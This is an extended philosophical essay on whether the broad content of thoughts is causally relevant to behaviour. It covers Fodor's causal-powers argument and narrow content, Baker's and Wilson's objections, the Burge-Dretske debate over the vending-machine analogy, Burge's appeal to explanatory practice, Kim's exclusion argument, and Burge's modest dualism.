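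Stephen Stich noticed a way around this. Suppose water is President Bush's favourite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favourite drink lead to drilling for water, so the same content would pass under this new description. Fodor therefore added that a property also fails if a statement of this form is a conceptual truth: if B is a property of water behaviour and my thoughts are about water, then my behaviour has B. He thought this was a conceptual truth for water thoughts, whatever B might be. By contrast, it is not a conceptual truth that if headaches are painful, then thinking about topology puts one in a painful state. That could be true, but only because thinking about topology happens to cause headaches, which nobody could know from the meanings of the words.

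### Narrow content

To preserve a causal role for thought, Fodor proposed that the twins share another kind of content. Broad content is the ordinary kind, which differs between the twins because their surroundings do. Narrow content supervenes on what is inside the person, so duplicates must share it. In *Psychosemantics* Fodor treated narrow content as a rule that assigns a broad content to each set of surroundings. Nora's thought and Twin Nora's thought have the same rule, which gives a thought about aluminium on Earth and a thought about twalum on the other planet. The twin case is therefore no reason to think that narrow content has no effects, although the exclusion argument would still apply to it.

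Everyday explanations give this proposal some support. Egan describes Brian Loar's case of finding a diary without knowing which planet it comes from. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We understand why the writer didn't swim, and learning the chemistry of the sea would add nothing to the explanation. Loar concluded that ordinary psychological explanations can depend on how a person conceives of things, which the twins share, rather than on which liquid she is thinking about.

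Narrow content is hard to state in any particular case. The words "that aluminium is light" give the content of Nora's thought but not of Twin Nora's, and English has no sentence for what the two thoughts share. Loar answered that we can identify the shared content indirectly, for example by quoting someone's words and adding facts that help us interpret them. But it is also unclear why this shared content should count as content. A rule for assigning contents is not about anything, and is neither true nor false, until we specify the surroundings.

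Fodor gave up narrow content in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). He had come to think that psychologists need only broad content, because cases like the twins do not occur in practice and a science need not cover every case that philosophers can imagine. If so, broad content would reliably predict what people do, but that would not make it causally relevant, since a falling barometer reliably predicts storms without causing them.

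### A quiz show and a spaceship

Baker argues that Fodor's condition does not exclude broad content. In English, "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and the less valuable nephrite. She imagines another community that uses the word only for jadeite. Two women who are physical duplicates, one from each community, appear on identical quiz shows. Neither knows that there are two such minerals. Each host holds up a piece of nephrite and asks what it is, and each woman replies, "The stone is jade."

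The English speaker is right and wins the grand prize, while the other woman is wrong and wins nothing. Their beliefs differ in content, because the English speaker's is true if the stone is either mineral and the other woman's is true only if it is jadeite. According to Baker, this difference explains why one answer wins and the other loses. It isn't a conceptual truth that a belief with a certain content leads to a winning answer, since the same answer would win nothing outside a quiz show. So broad content meets Fodor's condition.

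A natural reply is that if the contestants were swapped without anyone noticing, the English speaker would lose in the other studio and her duplicate would win. Baker answers by moving the contest to an international Quiz Show Olympics, where translators work out what each contestant means, so the duplicates would get different results on the same stage.

Gaukroger discusses a similar case that Burge had used in 1989. Putnam's twins are on a spaceship that carries both water and twater. Chloe, who brings the drinks, knows which planet each man grew up on. When both ask for "water", she gives water to one and twater to the other. The twins are in the same place and make the same sounds, but their requests have different effects.

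Gaukroger replies that Chloe is responding to what she knows about the men's histories, which she did not learn from the contents of their thoughts. If the men changed seats while she was fetching the drinks, each would get the wrong one. Gaukroger also imagines that Chloe hates people from the other planet and punches the twin when he asks for a drink. It would be absurd to conclude that thoughts about twater have the power to get people punched. The same reply seems to work against Baker's example of the translators, who need to know only which community each woman comes from. In both cases, someone's knowledge of the speaker's background explains the different treatment, and that background also gives the speaker's words their meaning.

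Baker also objects that Fodor's earlier test excludes too much. If causal powers are whatever stays the same when we swap two things, then being a planet is not a causal power either, because the drifting duplicate would orbit the star just as the planet did if we put it in the planet's place. Baker tries several versions of the test and finds none that excludes content while allowing planets.

Gaukroger's distinction between present and past relations suggests an answer. In an example of Gareth Evans's, two men in different rooms each think "My cat is in this room", and each searches his own room. Each man's thought is about the room he is in now, so swapping the men would change what their thoughts are about and cannot show what difference this relation makes. Being a planet also depends on a present relation, because a rock that leaves its star stops being a planet. Nora's relation to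 aluminium depends mostly on her past, so she keeps it when she moves. When she arrives on the other planet, she is still thinking about aluminium, and she still reaches for the twalum foil. The test can therefore show what difference her relation to aluminium makes, though it can't show what difference being a planet makes.

Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, objects to the 1991 condition on other grounds. The condition could exclude all content only if every statement about the effects of content were a conceptual truth, and "Stella turned on the tap because she wanted water" is not one. Fodor could reply that Stella's twin, who wanted twater, turned on her tap too, so Stella's wanting water rather than twater made no difference. Wilson finds it puzzling that a merely possible twin should matter, since being a planet still explains things even though a duplicate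 of the same rock might not be a planet. But the duplicate rock moves along a different path, whereas Stella's twin moves exactly as Stella does.

### Species, hearts and Elvis

Wilson's main criticism is that Fodor uses "causal powers" in two senses, each of which makes one of Fodor's premises false. If the term covers only what a thing can do because of its own make-up, then it is false that sciences classify things by their causal powers. Biologists assign animals to species partly by ancestry, so two animals with the same biochemistry could belong to different species. Doctors group viral diseases by their cause, and anthropologists call a practice a taboo because of its place in a society. If the term also covers relations and histories, then it is false that causal powers supervene on local microstructure.

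Wilson considers the reply that relational categories are only a first step. Survivors of the bombing of Hiroshima may have unusually high rates of a certain cancer, but damage to their cells causes the cancer now, and the same damage would cause it in anyone. Scientists could therefore replace the historical category with one based on cell damage. An individualist thinks that Nora's history with aluminium likewise matters only through its effects on her brain.

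Not every relational category can be replaced like this. Wilson (1993), in *Against A Priori Arguments for Individualism*, gives the example of highly specialised species, which tend to die out in ecological catastrophes. A species is highly specialised if it has a narrow range of survival strategies compared with its competitors, and he sees no way to separate this into a property of the animals alone and a relation that explains nothing. This is good evidence that relational properties can be causally relevant. But a species' relations to its competitors and habitat continue to affect whether it survives, whereas Nora's past dealings with aluminium seem to affect her movements only through her brain.

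*Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws* (Crawford 2003) reports Burge's 1995 reply to Fodor, which uses an example closer to content. Two organs have exactly the same internal structure, but one is a heart and the other pumps waste in a different kind of animal. If we exchanged them, each would do the other's job, so by Fodor's test they have the same causal powers and biologists should classify them together. Burge objects that a science may be interested in how a thing works in its normal environment. Fodor treats that environment as just one more context for testing the thing, which Burge calls "an assimilation of the special sciences to physics".

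How much this shows depends on what we want to explain. The fact that the organ is a heart doesn't help explain why the muscle contracts, since the waste pump contracts in the same way, but the fact that it pumps blood does help explain how the animal gets oxygen to its tissues. Similarly, the fact that Nora's thoughts are about aluminium may not help explain why her arm moves, but it could still help explain how she manages to find and use aluminium. Fodor's argument is strong if behaviour is just bodily movement, but much weaker if behaviour includes dealing successfully with particular things.

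Gaukroger thinks we could do without broad content even then. If we know what is going on inside Nora and where she is, we can predict that she will pick up the local metal. If we know only that she is thinking about aluminium, and someone has secretly moved her to the other planet, we will wrongly predict that she will pick up aluminium. This shows that location matters. But people are rarely moved between planets, and we usually predict what others will do from what they think, without knowing the state of their brains.

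Egan concludes that psychology need not be individualistic, and that whether it is depends on what psychologists are trying to explain. A psychologist studying the mechanism behind an ability can probably ignore the person's surroundings, but one studying how people behave in a particular society probably can't. She also argues that mental causation requires only that each particular mental state be physically realised in the brain. Physical realisation is enough for the thirsty woman's belief to cause her to drink, but it doesn't guarantee that the belief does so because it is about water.

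Crawford complains that Burge gives many examples of relational properties that affect causal powers but never directly argues that the contents in the twin cases do. Crawford agrees with Fodor that a scientific psychology should classify the twins together, but he thinks Fodor was wrong to infer from this that all causal powers in psychology depend only on the brain. Fodor had shown at most that the particular relational properties in Putnam's and Burge's examples do not affect causal powers, and other relational properties might.

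He compares two pairs of properties. If an exact duplicate replaced the sun, the Earth would still move in an ellipse, so its path depends on its orbiting a star but not on which of the two stars it orbits. Similarly, when Roxanne, a devoted fan, sees Elvis Presley and asks him for his autograph, her request depends on her seeing someone who looks like Elvis. She would have asked a perfect double too, and she would have walked past Elvis if he had been in disguise. Seeing someone who looks like Elvis is a relational property, but she could equally have had it in front of the double.

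An individualist will answer that the man's appearance affects Roxanne only through her eyes and brain, and that she would also ask for an autograph if she were hallucinating. Crawford admits this, but says that if nobody in front of her had looked like Elvis, she would not have been hallucinating him and would have asked nobody. This reasonably supports the claim that her relation to the man's appearance matters, but it doesn't show that broad content is a cause. Roxanne's thought is about Elvis, not about everyone who looks like him, and on Crawford's account the fact that it is about Elvis in particular does nothing to make her ask.

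## Burge's reply to Dretske: content and the facts that underlie it

Fred Dretske agreed with Burge that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings and history. He also agreed that what a thought is about affects what the thinker does. But he found it hard to see how both could be true, while Burge saw no difficulty. They argued about this in *Reflections and Replies* (2003), a collection edited by Martin Hahn and Bjørn Ramberg in which philosophers comment on Burge's work and he answers them.

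"Epiphenomenalism: Reply to Dretske" is Burge's answer to Dretske's chapter "Burge on Mentalistic Explanations, or Why I Am Still Epiphobic". Epiphobia is a joking name for the fear that epiphenomenalism might be true. Reboul (2004) summarises both pieces in a review of *Reflections and Replies*. The version of Burge's argument here is partly a reconstruction. Reboul reports its main claims, but some of the steps between them are inferences from Burge's other work, and most of the examples are not his.

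### The soprano and the coin

The soprano whose high note shatters a glass comes from Dretske's earlier book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he calls her words "supplications". A listener who understood these pleas might come to help her. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, which quotes the passage, Dretske was looking for cases in which a thing's meaning does help to explain what happens. He also held that meaning could explain behaviour only if it was causally relevant to it.

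Dretske's 2003 chapter uses the example of a vending machine that gives out Cokes in exchange for quarters. Its makers designed it for quarters, but it would work just as well with any piece of metal that was similar in the right ways, such as size and shape. Those properties are intrinsic, meaning that the coin has them because of its own make-up alone. Being a quarter is not intrinsic because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a quarter has to come from a United States mint, and a good counterfeit could match it in every other way. So the coin's size and shape cause the machine to release the can, and the fact that it is a quarter, and therefore worth 25 cents, plays no part in causing that.

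The coin is a better model for belief than the soprano is. A soprano can sing almost any word on a high note, so we can infer little about the meaning from the pitch. But nearly everything with the size and shape of a quarter is a quarter, and anyone who sees Gus put a quarter in the machine can predict that he will get a Coke. In the same way, the content of the thirsty woman's belief could help us predict what she will do without being causally relevant to it.

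Dretske thought the problem arose mainly for behaviour that we describe as movement, without mentioning what the movement is directed at. If someone asks why the woman's arm moved forward by thirty centimetres, a physiologist can answer in terms of nerves and muscles, without appealing to a belief whose content depends on her past dealings with water.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about narrow content, the kind of content that Fodor thought physical duplicates share, by comparing it to a coin's "narrow value". A quarter and a perfect counterfeit would share narrow value, because anything with that make-up must have it. Narrow value would go along with whatever works the machine, so someone might appeal to it to save a role for the coin's value. But it is hardly value, because a counterfeit with plenty of it would still be worth nothing. Dretske and Burge both wanted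 ordinary content to matter, so neither could have been satisfied with narrow content instead.

### Why Dretske was puzzled

The abstract of Dretske's "Mental Causation" (1999) sets out how he saw the problem. Epiphenomenalism seems to follow from three premises:

1. Meaning is extrinsic. What a mental state means depends on how it is related to other things.
2. Causality is intrinsic. What a state causes depends on its own make-up.
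3. When reasons explain behaviour, those reasons cause it.

Philosophers who want to avoid epiphenomenalism usually deny premise 1 or premise 2. Dretske found both denials equally implausible, so he denied premise 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took behaviour to be the whole process in which a mental state causes a bodily movement, rather than just the movement. A reason is part of that process, so it can explain the behaviour without causing it. A passage from his "Minds, Machines, and Money", reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 05*, compares evolution and learning to the engineers who design a vending machine. Roughly, the value of quarters explains why the engineers made the machine respond to their size and shape, and meaning could similarly explain why a brain state came to control a movement.

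Dretske never doubted that beliefs affect behaviour in virtue of their contents. He wrote that he could be puzzled about how things work in a certain way "while conceding that things do work that way". Someone can know that birds find their way across oceans and still be puzzled about how they do it. To remove Dretske's puzzlement, Burge had to show that nothing about content makes its role especially puzzling, rather than just insist that it has that role.

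### Burge's distinction

Burge had been writing about the question for more than a decade, in papers including "Individuation and Causation in Psychology" (1989), "Mind-Body Causation and Explanatory Practice" (1993) and a 1995 reply to Fodor. His reply to Dretske separates the two questions raised by the 1989 title: what makes a mental state the kind of state it is, and what the state causes.

According to Reboul, Burge accepted that some relational properties and some higher-level properties are causally irrelevant, but denied that all of them are. He thought that Dretske's worry came from confusing a mental event, as its content individuates it, with the relational facts that underlie the content. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

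1. Some relational properties are idle with respect to some effects, as the coin's value is with respect to the release of the can.
2. It does not follow that every relational property is idle with respect to every effect.
3. The content of a mental event is part of what makes it the kind of event it is.
4. A causal explanation can therefore cite the event as one with that content, for example as a belief that there is water in the glass.
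5. The facts that give the event its content may be distant or long past, and they need not act on the effect.
6. So the fact that they do not act on the effect is no reason to think that the content is idle.

Dretske could accept steps 1 and 2. They matter because the vending machine is only an analogy, and an argument is needed to show that a belief's content is like a coin's value rather than like a relational property that has effects. Wilson's highly specialised species, which die out more often in catastrophes, show that some relational properties do have effects.

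Step 3 concerns individuation. In *Burge on Mental Causation*, Delić (2019) contrasts psychologists, who group states by what they represent, with neuroscientists, who group them by the intrinsic properties of the body. A psychologist studying the belief that a glass contains water would group together everyone who has that belief, even if their brains differed in many ways.

Step 5 is easier to see in the case of Nora, who thinks that aluminium is light. Her thought is about aluminium partly because she once cooked in aluminium pans and learned the word from people who knew the metal. Suppose she now picks up a roll of foil because she thinks it is aluminium. The pans help to determine which thought she has, and the thought makes her pick up the foil. Someone who explains her action by citing this thought is therefore not claiming that the old pans moved her arm.

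A question Tim Crane raises in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality* shows why it is tempting to confuse content with the facts that underlie it. He is in London, thinking about Chicago, and his thought represents Chicago because of some relation between him and the city. He says that "nothing short of magic" seems able to make that relation immediately responsible for what he does in London. If this means that Chicago would have to move his arm from across the Atlantic, Burge has a good answer. The thought that moves his arm occurs in London, and Chicago's role is to help make it a thought about Chicago.

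The answer also shows that Dretske's premise that causality is intrinsic is ambiguous. The premise could mean that distant things affect a person's body only through what is nearby, which Burge had already accepted when he wrote that causation is local. It could also mean that an event has its effects only in virtue of its intrinsic properties. Dretske's argument needs this stronger claim, which doesn't follow from the weaker one.

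### A cry for help, a debt, a heart and a belief

Suppose that the soprano's word is "Help!" and that she is not acting. The glass shatters, and a stagehand runs towards her. The word means what it does because of how English speakers use it, and their habits are no closer to the stagehand than to the glass. So if the meaning is relevant to his running but not to the shattering, the reason must be something other than the remoteness of those habits, most obviously that the stagehand understands English.

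This supports Burge, but less than it seems to. When the stagehand learned English, his brain changed so that this sound would make him run. He would still have run if everyone else had started using the word differently that morning without his knowing. He ran because of what he took the word to mean, which is the content of one of his own thoughts. So unless we already accept that the contents of thoughts have effects, the example does not show that meaning does.

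The events at the mint do nothing to release the can, and neither does the coin's being a quarter. Being a quarter does matter if the effect is that the machine's owner settles a debt with the takings, because nobody can settle a debt with counterfeit money, however well made. But that follows from what settling a debt is, so Fodor would call it a conceptual truth and no evidence of a causal power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar proposal about belief, on which the content of the woman's belief is relevant to her trying to get water, while the belief's physical properties are relevant to the movement of her arm. Fodor's objection about drilling for water applies to this proposal too.

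The heart may seem a clearer case. On a common view, an organ is a heart because its function is to pump blood, and it has that function because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Those animals are dead and don't act on anyone's heart today, but nobody concludes that hearts don't pump blood. Doctors also rely on function when they explain swollen ankles by heart failure, because a failing heart is still a heart but no longer performs its function properly. So scientists cite kinds in causal explanations without supposing that the facts that determine membership in those kinds act in the body.

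However, the heart example doesn't settle whether *being a heart* is causally relevant. Suppose some tissue formed by chance with exactly the structure of a heart. On the historical view of function, it would not be a heart, because it would have no history of selection. But if a surgeon connected it to the right blood vessels, it would pump blood just as well. So although a heart's structure and present connections matter to the circulation, it may not pump blood in virtue of the history of selection that partly makes it a heart.

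Burge can likewise say that the thirsty woman's belief moved her arm and that her past dealings with water did not. This removes one reason to think that the content has no causal role. But her twin's arm would move in the same way, and the distinction between a content and the facts that fix it does not explain what difference the content makes to the movement.

### Dretske's best rejoinder

Dretske could accept Burge's distinction and still be puzzled, because it also applies to the coin. A coin's being a quarter is distinct from the events at the mint, since those events are over and the coin is a quarter now, inside the machine. Confusing the two would be the mistake Burge describes. But even after we separate them, the coin's being a quarter plays no part in releasing the can. A property can therefore be distinct from the remote facts behind it, and belong to something present and active,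 yet have no causal role.

To put the rejoinder more exactly, let N be the coin's intrinsic make-up and H its history. A coin is a quarter only if it has both N and H. Something with N but not H would release the can in the same way, so having H as well makes no difference to what the machine does. Now let N be the state of the woman's brain and H her history with water. If having a belief about water consists in having both N and H, and if N would have moved her arm in the same way with a different history, then the belief's being about water seems to do no more to move her arm than H does.

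Burge could object that no particular N is part of believing that there is water in the glass, since people with different brains can believe it. But each person who believes it has some brain state that would have caused the same movements if her history had given it a different content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of local property a "causal surrogate" for the content. Some philosophers infer from such surrogates that a scientific psychology does not need content, though neither Dretske nor Burge drew that conclusion.

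Burge's distinction therefore answers only the argument that content does nothing because the facts that fix it are far away or in the past. The vending machine example does not rely on distance. A quarter and a piece of metal just like it have the same effect on the machine, and they would even if the mint stood next to it. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, describes the corresponding worry about minds, that our mental states could have lacked their contents and still had the same effects. He argues that this possibility does not justify the worry, because the causal powers of mental states need not supervene on what is inside the head. He thinks that even Dretske concedes too much to the other side.

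### What Burge needs

Burge could resist by rejecting the comparison with the coin. The coin is a single object with both a make-up and a history, so we can ask which of the two released the can. We can ask the same question about a belief only if the belief is a brain event that has a content as well as physical properties, and Burge denies that it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that content is essential to a thought, so a thought with a different content would be a different thought. But the brain event that occurs when the woman thinks about water could have occurred in someone who was thinking about twater, so the thought and the brain event are not the same event. Reboul reports that Burge ends his reply to Dretske by rejecting materialism about mental events, and this argument may be part of the reason.

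If Burge is right, it makes no sense to ask what the woman's belief would have caused if it had kept its physical properties and lost its content. But we can still compare her with her twin, who has a different thought but whose arm moves in the same way, and ask whether the difference between their thoughts matters to how their arms move. Burge's view also implies that there are two events, a belief and a brain event, that each seem sufficient for the movement. Kim's exclusion argument applies to such cases, so Burge avoids Dretske's comparison only by relying more heavily on his reasons for rejecting Kim's argument.

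He could instead question whether a physical duplicate is the right comparison. We would ordinarily compare the woman with how she would have been if she had believed something else. If she had believed that the glass contained petrol, for instance, she would not have reached for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a conditional like this can be true merely because the content goes reliably with some state of her brain. But the coin passes the same test, since Gus would not have got a Coke if he had put in a dime instead of a quarter. A test that makes the woman's belief about water relevant to her reaching therefore also makes the coin's being a quarter relevant to the Coke, which Dretske's example was supposed to rule out.

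So Burge needs a relevant difference between the belief and the coin. One candidate is that the coins that work the machine all share a few intrinsic properties, and an engineer who has listed these no longer needs to mention quarters. Nobody has a similar list for the belief that there is water in the glass. One person believes it because she filled the glass and another because a waiter told him, and their brain states may have little in common that we could describe without mentioning what they believe. If so, it would be much harder for psychologists to do without beliefs than for engineers to do without the category of quarters.

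This is a good reason to keep content in psychology, but not yet a reason to prefer content that depends on the environment. Thirsty people on the other planet who think their glasses contain twater reach for them too. A category that included both groups would cover more cases than the belief about water does, and Fodor wanted narrow content for roughly this purpose.

Burge's own argument relies more on how scientists classify and explain things. In the 1993 paper, he argues that a proper understanding of these practices gives strong initial reasons to think that mental and physical properties do not exclude one another as causes. Delić objects that this argument is inadequate without an account of mental causation. The same objection applies to Burge's reply to Dretske. If content makes a belief the kind of belief it is, we can identify which belief made the woman reach for the glass, but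 Dretske was asking how the belief could do so in virtue of its content. Burge could answer that geologists and biologists explain events by relational and higher-level properties without first having a theory of how such properties cause anything, and that psychologists don't need one either.

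## Burge's argument from psychological explanation, and its critics

Burge defended that answer in "Mind-Body Causation and Explanatory Practice" (1993). He thought that philosophers who worried about epiphenomenalism had misjudged which of their beliefs were most secure. Delić quotes him as writing that "materialist metaphysics has been given more weight than it deserves." These philosophers started from general principles about the physical world and asked whether thoughts could still have effects, whereas Burge started from explanations of behaviour that already work and asked whether the principles had enough support to cast doubt on those explanations.

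His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We learn what causes what mainly from successful causal explanations, in science and in everyday life.
2. People successfully explain what others think and do by citing the contents of their beliefs and desires, and psychologists refine these explanations.
3. These explanations are causal.
4. So we have strong reason to believe that mental states have effects in virtue of their contents.
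5. No metaphysical premise that implies the opposite has as much support.
6. So if such a premise conflicts with psychological explanation, we should give up the premise.

The first step is plausible. Doctors found out that viruses cause colds by studying colds, not by working out what causation is. Philosophers have to test a theory of causation against cases like this, so the theory can hardly be more secure than the cases.

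In support of the second step, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports Burge's claim that we need psychological explanation even to understand physical science. Suppose a physicist comes to believe that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause because she has read about a long series of experiments. We explain her belief by what she read and how she reasoned from it. An epiphenomenalist could reply that her brain states alone caused the belief, and that brains have developed so that such states usually lead from one truth to another. This reply is coherent, but accepting it means giving up the ordinary explanation of why anyone believes the premise that is supposed to threaten content's causal role.

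The third step is easier to doubt. "Gus got a Coke because he put in a quarter" is a successful explanation that sounds causal, though the coin's being a quarter does nothing to release the can. So an explanation can succeed even though it mentions a causally irrelevant property. Burge could answer that an engineer can replace this explanation with a better one, while nobody can yet replace explanations in terms of content. Bernard Kobes, in a survey of Burge's views in *The Waning of Materialism* (Koons and Bealer 2010), stresses that there is no serious sign of a replacement. This reply would make the argument depend on the state of psychology, and the argument would be weaker if neuroscientists learned to explain actions without mentioning what people think. Burge accepts that explanations are fallible and that scientists sometimes reduce one kind to another. He denies only that a general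 principle about causes can substitute for a better explanation.

It is also unclear which kind of content the argument supports. Burge imagines a creature whose visual system is attuned to cracks, and an internal duplicate elsewhere whose visual system is attuned to shadows. He argues that the first sees cracks as cracks and the second sees shadows as shadows, and that vision scientists such as David Marr classify perceptual states this way. If he is right about vision science, successful explanations already use content that depends on the environment. But if both creatures would step aside in the same way, that content will matter more for explaining how the first one avoids cracks than for explaining how its legs move.

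### Causal powers and the extra "bump"

Burge agrees that physical causation has no gaps for mental causes to fill. But he rejects the stronger claim that events have physical effects only in virtue of their physical properties, which is how philosophers often understand the completeness of physical causation. In his view, an event's causal powers depend on the properties scientists need to describe the causal patterns that events of its kind enter into, and different sciences describe different patterns.

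A physiologist would describe how signals from the thirsty woman's brain make her muscles contract as she reaches, without needing to mention beliefs. A psychologist would treat the same reach as part of a pattern in which she would go to the kitchen if she thought the glass was empty, or ask a friend for water if she could not get up. Burge argues that the physiologist's account shows only that physical properties determine the causal powers that matter to physical explanation. To show that they determine all the event's causal powers, someone would have to show that psychological explanations are not causal or do not describe a real pattern, and Burge says nobody has shown either.

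One might object that a thing's causal powers shouldn't depend on what scientists want to explain, since a virus could give people colds before there were any doctors. Burge can reply that the patterns exist whether or not anyone describes them, and that scientists' interests determine only which patterns they look for. This reply is reasonable, but an epiphenomenalist will accept that the psychological pattern exists and ask whether content produces it or merely accompanies whatever does.

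In *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, Tim Crane raises a different objection to the completeness principle. He argues that the principle is trivial if "physical" just means whatever is needed to make it true. If "physical" means the properties that appear in the laws of physics, the principle counts against biological causes as well as mental ones. This second point also needs the exclusion principle, since a sufficient cause in physics rules out a biological cause only if an effect cannot have both.

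Burge says that the physiological and psychological explanations account for "the same physical effect as the outcome of two very different patterns of events". Some of his other remarks suggest that the two sciences explain different things, with physiologists explaining the movement of the arm and psychologists explaining the attempt to get water. That would avoid the exclusion argument, but it conflicts with his claim that the effect is the same, so he needs another reason for thinking that the causes do not compete.

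His reason is that people who think mental and physical causes compete are picturing a mental cause as a physical one, which gives the effect an extra "bump". Suppose two people seem to be pushing a stalled car. If the first person's push accounts for all of the car's acceleration, the second person cannot be pushing too, since another push would have made the car go faster. Someone who thinks of the woman's belief as a second push will conclude that it contributes nothing, since the neurons already account for her movement. But Burge sees no reason to expect a belief to supply energy or force. It makes the kind of difference that psychologists specify, for example that she would not have reached for the glass if she had thought it contained petrol, and this doesn't require a gap in the physical process.

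Burge's diagnosis explains why the exclusion principle is tempting, and Kim's demand for productive causation suggests that he did hold something like the picture Burge criticises. But the diagnosis doesn't refute the principle. Kim's premises are about sufficient causes, not pushes, so he can still ask what a second cause contributes when the first is already sufficient. Burge has to reply that the first is sufficient only for a physical explanation, which is the point in dispute.

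In a 2007 postscript to the paper, Burge also attacked a step of the exclusion argument. Kim assumed that the belief M depends on a neural property P, which causes the next neural event. If anti-individualism is true, a thought usually depends on much more than the brain. Nora's belief that aluminium is light depends on pans she used years ago and on people who taught her the word, but that whole set of facts does not cause the signal to her arm.

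Burge's point counts against the version of the argument in which the cause of the movement is also the base on which the belief depends. Neal Judisch, in another chapter of the Koons and Bealer collection, explains why Kim doesn't need that assumption. The movement still has a sufficient physical cause, presumably in Nora's brain, and her belief is still distinct from that cause. The exclusion principle then rules out the belief as a cause of the movement, whatever the belief depends on. Burge's point even makes the belief and the brain event look more separate than before.

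### Davidson's sunburn

Many physicalists would reply that the belief and the brain event are the same event, so there is no second cause, at least among events. Burge had argued against this identity since 1979. The event in Nora's brain when she thinks that aluminium is light could have accompanied a thought about twalum instead, and Burge holds that this would have been a different thought. So the brain event could have occurred without her thought, and the two are distinct.

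Davidson replied with the example of a sunburn. Burnt skin is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a lamp could have produced an exactly similar burn that was not a sunburn. Yet nobody concludes that a sunburn is something in addition to the condition of the skin. Similarly, a brain event could count as a thought about aluminium because of its history, and that same event could have had a different history and a different content.

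Burge agrees about sunburns but denies that thoughts are like them. A doctor can identify the damage, and explain how it develops and heals, without mentioning the sun. Its being a sunburn is therefore only a further fact about something we can identify independently. We have no comparable way to identify a thought. Psychologists and ordinary people identify thoughts by who has them, when they occur and what their contents are, and no known description of the brain lets us pick out the same events. If someone says that Nora's thought might have been about something else, Burge asks which event they mean, since they had identified it only as a thought with that content.

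This is a good reply to the analogy, but it leaves a gap in the argument. Perhaps we identify thoughts by their contents only because we know so little about the brain. People likewise identified water by its look and taste before they knew any chemistry, and neither is essential to it. Burge answers by appealing to his general method, which is to decide what exists, and what makes it the thing it is, by looking at the explanations we have. He sees no reason to expect that future scientists will identify thoughts in some other way. A philosopher who gives more weight to the history of chemistry will want to suspend judgment.

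Kobes gives a version of the argument that does not require comparing Nora with anyone else. Her relation to aluminium is part of what makes her thought the thought it is, but nothing so far away is part of what makes a brain event the event it is. The thought and the brain event therefore have different natures, so they are different things. In "Modest Dualism", his response to Kobes, Burge accepts this version and calls his original argument "decisive".

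### Are thoughts made of brain events?

A physicalist can accept all this and say that brain events compose thoughts without being identical to them. The usual comparison is with a marble statue, which consists of nothing except marble but is not identical to it, because a sculptor could have carved the same marble into a different statue. Similarly, the same neural events could compose a thought about aluminium in one place and a thought about twalum in another. Burge considers this the least implausible form of materialism, but he rejects it too.

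Part of Burge's argument is that there is little evidence that thoughts are made of neural events. Some neurons in the retina fire in patterns that match the light falling on them, and further into the visual system, lines of neurons fire when an animal sees an edge. But in 2010 he thought that scientists had not seriously begun to find such matches for thoughts such as that all humans are mortal. Even good matches would not be enough to convince him. He also wants scientists to explain what thoughts do by what neural events do, as chemists explain what molecules do by what their atoms do.

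Historians identify the Battle of Hastings by its physical parts, such as the soldiers and their movements, but nobody identifies a thought by its parts in the brain. Dependence on surroundings alone doesn't distinguish thoughts from the battle, since the battle was also the event it was partly because of its place in history.

Burge's other argument concerns reasoning. Suppose someone thinks that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, and concludes that Socrates is mortal. The argument then runs as follows:

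1. The logical structure of the first two thoughts is part of what causes the conclusion.
2. If thoughts consist of neural events, this causation must consist of causation by the neural parts, acting through their physical relations.
3. Physical relations, such as forces and chemical bonds, have no logical structure.
4. It is hard to see how causation by parts related in this way could add up to causation by logical structure.
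5. So thoughts are probably not composed of neural events.

A second version of the argument does not rely on causation. Physical bonds hold the parts of a material thing together, while the parts of a thought are related logically, as "Socrates" is to "is mortal" in the thought that Socrates is mortal. Burge infers that a thought is not a material thing.

The obvious objection is that wholes often have a structure that is absent from the relations between their smallest parts. A printed sentence has a grammar, even though the bonds between its ink molecules are not grammatical. Burge could answer that the sentence has a grammar only because of the people who write and read it. He gives this kind of answer to the suggestion that computers show how a physical process can be reasoning, arguing that people have designed the computer's states to express their own reasoning. This description fits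 a program written line by line better than it fits a network that gets its weights from training.

Burge leaves open whether a robot could reason for itself. If one did, he says, its reasoning would depend on material processes without consisting of them, as ours does. At this point the argument rests almost entirely on the fourth step, and being unable to see yet how something could be true is not strong evidence that it is false. Burge describes these arguments as "very abstract" and offers them as grounds for rejecting composition provisionally.

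Kobes suggests how scientists could find evidence against composition. They might list every neural event that contributes to a decision, whether as a cause or as a background condition, while psychologists do the same for beliefs and desires. The two lists might correspond as wholes even though no group of neural causes corresponds to the particular belief that psychologists identify as the cause. Both explanations would be true, but the neural causes would not be parts of the mental cause. Kobes and Burge agree that nobody knows whether the brain is like this.

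Burge calls the resulting position modest dualism. He thinks that mental events depend on physical ones, and he is inclined to accept that two worlds with all the same physical facts would have all the same mental facts. He doesn't believe in souls that could exist without matter. Most nonreductive physicalists would agree with all of this, but they also hold that every mental event is physical, or at least consists of physical events. Burge denies both claims and says he is "no type of physicalist or materialist", because depending on something physical is not the same as being physical.

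This makes it harder for Burge to answer Kim. Bennett's reply to the exclusion argument requires the neural realiser to guarantee the mental property, but in Burge's view the event in Nora's brain could have occurred without her thought. The physical facts about the whole world may guarantee the thought, but those facts do not cause her arm to move.

### Kim on the question that remains

Kim accepted that thoughts have effects. In a 1998 reply to Burge, which Delić quotes, he wrote that the issue is "how to make our metaphysics consistent with mental causation". He thought the choice was between different accounts of how minds fit into the physical world, not between an obscure principle and a successful practice, as Burge had described it. We can't tell which account is right from our confidence in psychology. If the premises of the exclusion argument are jointly inconsistent with mental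 causation, then from our certainty that mental causation exists we can conclude that at least one premise is false, but not which one or why.

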